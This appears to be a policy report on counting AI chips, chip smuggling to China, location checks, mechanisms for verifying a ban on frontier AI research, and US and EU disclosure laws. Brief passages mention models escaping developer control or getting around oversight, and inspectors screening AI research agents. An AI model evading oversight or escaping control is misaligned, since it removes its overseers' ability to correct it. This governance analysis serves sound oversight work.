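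A chip can therefore be untraced without being hidden. Its buyer may have been too small to appear in an analyst's estimate. To keep its charts simpler, Epoch AI even includes in "Other" some companies whose holdings it can estimate confidently, such as Tesla. Some chips may not have reached their final owner yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers.

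A chip traced to an owner could also be part of a hidden programme, because the ownership figures don't show where a chip is or who is using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although it owned very little of that hardware. A secret project could rent from a large cloud company in the same way, and the chips it used would be counted as the cloud company's.

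Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is probably far too high for any one programme, which would need to have obtained every missing chip. But a hidden cluster could still exceed it, because chips can leave their recorded owner.

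### How small an error would matter

A 2 per cent error in a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 404,000, enough for four clusters of 100,000. Detecting that one such cluster was missing would require an error below 0.5 per cent, and detecting a missing cluster of 10,000 would require an error below 0.05 per cent.

Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Most of the ranges in *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90 per cent range from 113,423 to 191,482, a width of about 78,000 chips. Some errors cancel out when researchers add up many such figures, but errors with a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about prices, do not.

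Installation delays create an even larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Between 4 and 8 million could therefore have been legitimately waiting for installation.

A persistent gap in this kind of ledger would be better evidence of accounting errors than of hidden programmes. The problem will get worse as more chips are sold. Satariano and colleagues report a projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028, at which point a 2 per cent gap would be 4 million chips. Only a register of individual chips could be accurate enough, and inspectors would still need to visit sites to check its entries.

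### Chips smuggled to China

The best evidence of missing chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling these chips into China breaks American law, but selling them there is legal, and the buyer may be an ordinary company with no secret research. Smuggling figures therefore indicate how many chips can escape the records, but they don't measure how many are in hidden programmes.

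An influential early estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS researchers drew on reports from six news outlets and modelled two routes. Shell companies re-exported small quantities bought from resellers, while cloud companies serving as fronts bought much larger quantities and re-exported some of them. The researchers ran the model many times, varying the number of fronts and the size of their orders. As a rough check, they also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

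Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) listed individual allegations. Those from 2024 and 2025 add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. This total can't be compared directly with the CNAS figure, which covers one year and counts chips. In H100-equivalents, the CNAS median for 2024 is about 103,000, and Epoch AI's own modelled figure for that year is 159,000.

Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that strict compliance was a priority (*US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*), and it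 has denied knowing about the scheme.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the processors went. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

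| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | What the figure is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Imports minus inventory; under investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement, 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | US prosecution, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US prosecution, 2025 |

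The Hao Global figure is the best supported because it comes from a plea agreement, but it is less than 1 per cent of the total. Singapore also charged three men with fraud in 2025, in a case involving transactions worth $390 million.

Epoch AI then tried to estimate unreported smuggling. It reduced the alleged total to allow for false claims and failed shipments, then divided the result by an assumed detection rate. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from known cases arrived, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million. Epoch AI considers that range of rates plausible, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

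It also made a second estimate from the Chinese market, multiplying the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Together they suggest that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between them is only slightly reassuring, because some cases appear in both and the market method relies heavily on CNAS.

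Customs records are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but trade figures can differ because countries classify goods or record their origin differently.

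Smugglers have very likely moved at least tens of thousands of chips, and probably hundreds of thousands. In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia still described the known diversion as insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock but would be roughly a third of China's.

### Asking a chip where it is

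Location checks could show where chips are after they are sold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, which uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because network delays could explain it.

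The method relies on a secret key inside each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can depend on the method. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but they would need access to the data centres.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that location checks are untested and may not work. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require the checks, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could certainly do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae reports that *MIT Technology Review* judged signal-based checks the hardest option to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest.

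Nvidia has since moved partly towards Foster's position. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software collects data from servers and lets customers show US officials which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

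### Checking who rents the chips

A perfect record of the chips' locations would still not show who was using them, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any chips. Until recently US rules generally allowed this, and Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates.

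ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. It says uncertainty about renting and smuggling is the main reason the figure can't be more precise. It therefore recommends "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must.

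The US Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries on 17 November 2026, and new rules restricting remote access took effect two days later. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could materially affect its business. The company has reportedly also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". The revenue requirement is a crude check, since a provider could meet it and still rent a large cluster to a single customer it knew nothing about.

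### More investigators and a new law

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls, has had little money for this work. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made a profit of about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement was $55 million. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also proposed rewarding informants and requiring notice to the bureau whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. Those notices would supply many of the entries a ledger of chips now lacks.

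More investigators would probably do more to uncover past smuggling than to prevent it. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect afterwards than to intercept. But the Supermicro indictment came almost a year after the shipments of April and May 2025, and the servers could have completed several training runs by then.

Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved adding it to the annual defence legislation, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence package, as it has every year for half a century.

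The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, mention compliance costs as a concern for Nvidia. How well the law worked would depend on which tracking methods the department accepted. The bill also allows site inspections and sworn statements, and a sworn statement is much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip. Officials would not be able to switch off a chip they found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year requiring advanced chips to confirm that they have a valid licence before going online.

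The law would not cover American chips that stay in the United States, or chips made in China. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, and the Chinese company SMIC makes some of Huawei's processors. A complete count would therefore also need production records from China.

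## How could a ban on certain AI research be checked?

Even a good register of large AI clusters could miss a group of eight chips, which is enough for some important research. That would be a serious problem for anyone enforcing a ban on the research itself. No treaty contains such a ban, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that Scher co-wrote, combines controls on chips with restrictions on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. The drafters want those restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so that work on safe, specialised AI can continue. Scher starts from this draft and asks how governments could check that researchers were obeying it, without trying to settle which research the ban should cover.

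### What a small experiment can achieve

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. A cap on total computing equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s.

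The best-known item on Barnett's list is the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett puts the total at about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A single H100 running at a third of the top speed he gives for it could do that in about 33 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements needed a negligible number of FLOP, but some of these still took a lot of hardware to test. The test system for ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, was about as fast as 50 H100s.

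Barnett could count only what researchers had published, so his totals leave out most failed attempts and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The computing power used to develop each new improvement has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, a typical improvement will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But a site of that size draws about 1 MW and could look like a hotel or a supermarket from above.

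Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to think that small experiments are not enough. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when they tested many of the well-known improvements on small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. They then trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the size of 2023 training runs, switching from the LSTM to an early version of the Transformer would give a gain of about 350 times. That change, together with a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, accounts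 for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but most of its value appeared only in much larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to exploit, because a researcher with a few chips might see only a modest gain and move on.

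However, the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and under a ban they might look for methods that suit small clusters instead. Barnett also thinks this is plausible.

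Inspectors are unlikely to detect every first experiment from its use of computing power. They have a better chance of finding the people involved, since Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, or at least to make violations less likely, and groups them by target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
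|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, intelligence gathering | Investigators usually need a lead |
| Declared organisations that could easily do banned research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of research plans | Groups that never declare themselves |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of what users ask AI models to do | Chips that inspectors have not located |
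| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Securing AI models that could do the banned research | No evidence about who already has them |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, are meant to prevent violations or encourage compliance and would not detect anything themselves.

Some methods would give only indirect evidence. For example, inspectors could test new AI models for improvements that permitted research did not explain. Such an improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. But inspectors would need access to the models, and researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well enough for a surprising result to be strong evidence.

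Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at exposing covert projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated checks of their code and of how they use AI models.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower can reveal that a secret project exists, what it is for and who ordered it. Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards for exposing a state's secret AI project would need another source of money, since the state would be unlikely to pay a fine.

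Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them as likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses less confidence, because their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

An insider's warning can help check a ban only if somebody acts on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him for years, and the scandal became public only in 1998. A reporting channel for AI research would therefore need to reach someone outside the organisation who has a duty to investigate.

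Inspectors could interview researchers and officials without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could question each person separately, then look for contradictions between the accounts or between the accounts and the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. To guard against mistreatment, Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview. But if that government were running the secret project, its presence would make it much more dangerous for the researcher to answer honestly.

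Lie detectors would not solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people, inspectors who used it on 20,000 honest researchers would have 1,000 innocent suspects. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but investigating 1,000 people would be expensive, and it would be unpleasant for them.

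### Searches, auditors and research plans

Searches can produce firmer evidence than interviews. Researchers need notes, code and experiment logs, so a search of their computers may show what they did and when. Police already use warrants to search for this kind of evidence. For an international ban, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. That might prevent both a government from being lenient with its own researchers and a foreign authority from searching at will. The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's unused right to short-notice inspections. But inspectors need grounds for suspicion and a place to search, so warrants are mainly useful for following up tips. A search also works only if nobody warns the suspects.

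Resident auditors would work full time inside a known AI developer and could notice changes in staffing, meetings or experiments that visiting inspectors might miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI developer would be harder to watch, because a forbidden experiment may differ from a permitted one by only a few lines of code. No auditor could read all the code, so Scher proposes having an AI system screen it and report only possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to establish that the system had received all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

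A review of research plans would reveal what honest researchers intend to do. Developers would register experiments in advance, and the authorities would decide whether the ban covered them. Medical researchers already go through such reviews, though Scher thinks automation could make them much faster for AI experiments. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. Registration would also remove a common excuse, because a banned experiment could go ahead only if the authorities had misjudged the plan or the researchers had bypassed them.

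As in biology, though, reviewers would have to predict where research will lead, and they would learn nothing about a group that never submitted a plan.

### How much research would continue

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that banned research would become shameful, and that investors would stop funding it. He calls the figure speculative, and he has no comparable ban to base it on. He also says the figure depends on how credible enforcement is, so it can't be used as evidence that enforcement would work.

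Even a small share of researchers continuing despite the ban could matter. If 20,000 people worked on frontier research before the ban, 1 per cent would be 200. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them "core" contributors, so 200 skilled people in one place could run a serious programme. Those willing to break the law might also be unusually determined, or have a government protecting them.

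### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the size of a programme affects its secrecy:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>Nt</sup>

Here p is the chance that one person leaks the secret in a year, N is the number of people who know it, and t is the number of years. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N people stay silent for t years is (1 − p)ᴺᵗ. Subtracting that from 1 gives P, the chance of at least one leak.

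Suppose each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. For a programme of 500 people that lasts three years:

P = 1 − 0.999<sup>1,500</sup> = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, or 78 per cent.

With 50 people, the exponent falls to 150 and the chance of a leak to 14 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured p for AI researchers. Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis. His estimates range from about 0.0004 per cent a year for PRISM to 0.0245 per cent a year for the FBI tests. The table applies them to programmes lasting three years.

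| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | p = 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 4% | 0.06% |
| 287 (contributors to GPT-4) | 58% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 78% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1,254 (contributors to Google's Gemini) | 98% | 60% | 1.5% |

Grimes's own formula differs slightly and would give 69 per cent instead of 78 for the first example, but the uncertainty about p matters far more. For a programme of 500 people, his lowest and highest estimates of p give chances of a leak that differ by a factor of about 50.

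Grimes chose his assumptions to make p low, because he wanted to show that even discreet people could not keep a very large conspiracy secret. For PRISM, he assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a p about 100 times higher, and the chance of a leak from a 500-person programme would rise from 0.6 to 46 per cent. But p could also be too high, because all three of his cases came to light, and secrets that nobody has exposed may involve people who leak less. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his other assumptions probably outweigh it.

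The model also assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak, which is doubtful for people who work together. They may have passed the same vetting, believe in the same cause or fear the same police. If half of all secret programmes employed only loyalists who never leak, and everyone in the other half had a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking each year, the average p would still be 0.1 per cent. But the chance of a leak from a randomly chosen 500-person programme would be about 48 per cent instead of 78. In other programmes, a frightening accident or an unfair dismissal might lead several people to speak out at once.

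Time causes a similar difficulty. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the risk in any year does not depend on what happened before. But people may become more worried about a project, or more committed to it, as it advances.

Governments can also raise p, the chance that any one person in the programme exposes it in a given year. If rewards and safe reporting channels raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the chance of a leak from a 50-person programme over three years would rise from 14 to 36 per cent. The programme would still be more likely than not to stay secret. Compartmentalisation makes a leak less likely by reducing the number of people who know enough to expose the programme, but some people outside the core team, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers, may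 still notice something.

### When AI systems do the research

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses much further. Scher thinks AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking each year, having 20 people supervise work that now takes 500 would cut the chance of a leak over three years from 78 to 6 per cent. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, some people will probably remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

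Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer ethical and legal objections than closely monitoring people. Inspectors could screen the instructions that AI research agents receive and the code they write. Many AI companies already screen how customers use their models, and could fairly easily add AI research to their lists of forbidden uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Inspectors would also need to know where nearly all the relevant chips were, because running a model takes relatively few, and small models can run on consumer hardware.

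Inspecting AI agents may have less of a legal advantage over inspecting people than it seems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers it unlikely that American courts will give an AI system free-speech rights of its own, but expects them to protect text that a person produces by using AI as a tool. An AI research agent's records will often contain its user's ideas and instructions, so inspecting the agent can also mean inspecting the user.

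AI systems might themselves report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the idea of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could ignore the requirement, but the people who decided to do so could become whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that making current systems refuse to break agreements is probably feasible with a few years of work. Doing the same for much more capable systems could be extremely difficult, because developers would have to solve the general problem of making such systems follow human intentions.

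### Privacy and academic freedom

In the United States, the First Amendment would limit a research ban. Mark and Scher conclude that it protects AI research at universities and probably at companies too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified a result and forbade a scientist to publish it, the order would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication was sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

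It has rarely met that standard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The government could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

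They think a licensing system for releasing AI models would be easier to defend if it had clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A review of research plans might need similar safeguards. An outright ban on development would be legally riskier. In countries where protection for speech is weak, a ban would be easier to enforce and to abuse.

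Reviewing papers before publication would also make a ban harder to check. Inspectors can learn a lot from open scientific literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its nuclear work. If AI researchers had to submit every sensitive paper to a censor, a sudden silence in a field, like the one Flerov noticed in American physics journals, would no longer be a sign of a secret project.

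Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The most intrusive include monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where phones are not allowed. An official who wanted to search a critic's computer could claim to be looking for forbidden experiments. Whistleblower channels pose much less of this risk. Automated checks could protect privacy if they passed only suspicious findings to a human inspector, but innocent researchers would still work under constant observation.

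How much intrusion a ban requires depends mostly on how small an experiment it covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. A ban on research methods would have to cover smaller projects too, because much of the important work needs only a few chips. Governments could instead leave small experiments alone and concentrate on preventing anyone from using the results in a large training run. This would intrude on far fewer people, but algorithmic progress would continue.

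## What must AI developers and governments disclose today?

The main American and European laws on frontier AI require developers to report on their models but not to seek approval for their research. Legislators wrote most of these duties for models that reach customers, and far fewer apply to a model that a company uses only internally, for work such as writing code or running experiments.

If a large American developer had such a model today, California law would require it to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office would keep the summaries confidential, and the developer would not have to tell the public that the model existed. A smaller developer would not have to send the summaries. EU law might not apply to the model at all, and the federal government's review is voluntary.

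### A model that stays inside the company

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws' definitions, which are nearly the same. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting any later training that refines it. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

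A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, but the most informative public report is due only when it releases the model. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that deployment means making the model available to third parties. Internal use doesn't trigger the report, no matter how long it lasts or how capable the model is.

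A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must follow its framework, but it could publish one that doesn't mention any particular unreleased model.

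The confidential summaries come closest to covering a hidden model. A large developer must send one to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing. In New York, the office that receives the summaries must agree to any other schedule. The California statute does not specify what a summary should contain or whether it should name each model. A summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so its value depends on how thorough the company's own assessment was.

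Catastrophic risk also has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
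- escape the control of its developer or user.

A model that doubled the speed of a company's AI research would not automatically meet this definition, even though it is the kind of advance that rival companies, foreign governments and the public might most want to know about.

The laws prohibit a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It can still decline to comment. The rule might not cover a false denial that a model exists if the denial had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

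### Small companies and uncertain thresholds

Suppose a start-up has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. It rents 100,000 H100-equivalents and trains a model for slightly longer than the 18 days or so needed to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. If its revenue and that of its affiliates stays below $500 million, California does not require it to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk. It must report critical safety incidents, but little else unless it releases the model. Keeping a model off the market can therefore reduce a company's duties both by avoiding the release report and by keeping its revenue low.

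Whether a disclosure law applies can also depend on where a model is developed and used. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect covers every major developer in the world. But an unreleased model has no outside users. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model trained and used entirely in Texas.

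Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the laws cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Other companies may have passed the threshold without publishing their training compute, which California does not require in transparency reports. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

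New York will make the companies easier to identify. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to list its models. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any company required to file.

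### The rules compared

The table covers the three state laws, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and two voluntary federal arrangements.

| Rule | Who is covered | What is reported | To whom | Is it published? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; release reports; summaries of internal risk; critical incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and release reports, with redactions; not the summaries or incident reports | January 2026 |
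| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, if the model has a link to the state | As in California, plus the company's identity and owners | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of registered companies | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
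| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notice of crossing the threshold; technical documents; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary of training data and a list of the riskiest models; most other material stays confidential | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Access to models for cyber testing | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | No requirement to publish | Order signed June 2026 |
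| White House accord | Companies that signed | Commitments on internal controls and outside auditing | The government has not said how it will monitor them | No legal requirement | September 2026 |

Developers may redact even the documents they publish under the state laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, but not whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

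Illinois has the strongest check on what companies disclose. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to require independent safety audits. The auditor can read the company's unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. According to Latham & Watkins, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

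An auditor could discover that a company had used an unreleased model without the assessments its framework promised. But the law gives auditors access to the material they reasonably need to check compliance, not a general power to search for undisclosed projects. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to register with the state and protect whistleblowers start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the framework and audit requirements start a year later, in 2028. The act sets no later date for release reports or incident reports, so those duties should also begin in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' similar rules to act as a national standard in practice.

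The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million, and the other two states up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's act applies these penalties only to large developers. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but the act sets no comparable penalty for failing to do so.

### Europe and China

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act (2024) is a tenth of the American one. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the notice could come before training ends. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

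However, these duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Act's preamble adds that a provider using its own model in a product it sells has placed the model on the market. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could plausibly rely on this exception if it used an unreleased model only to write research code, but probably not if it used the model to screen job applicants.

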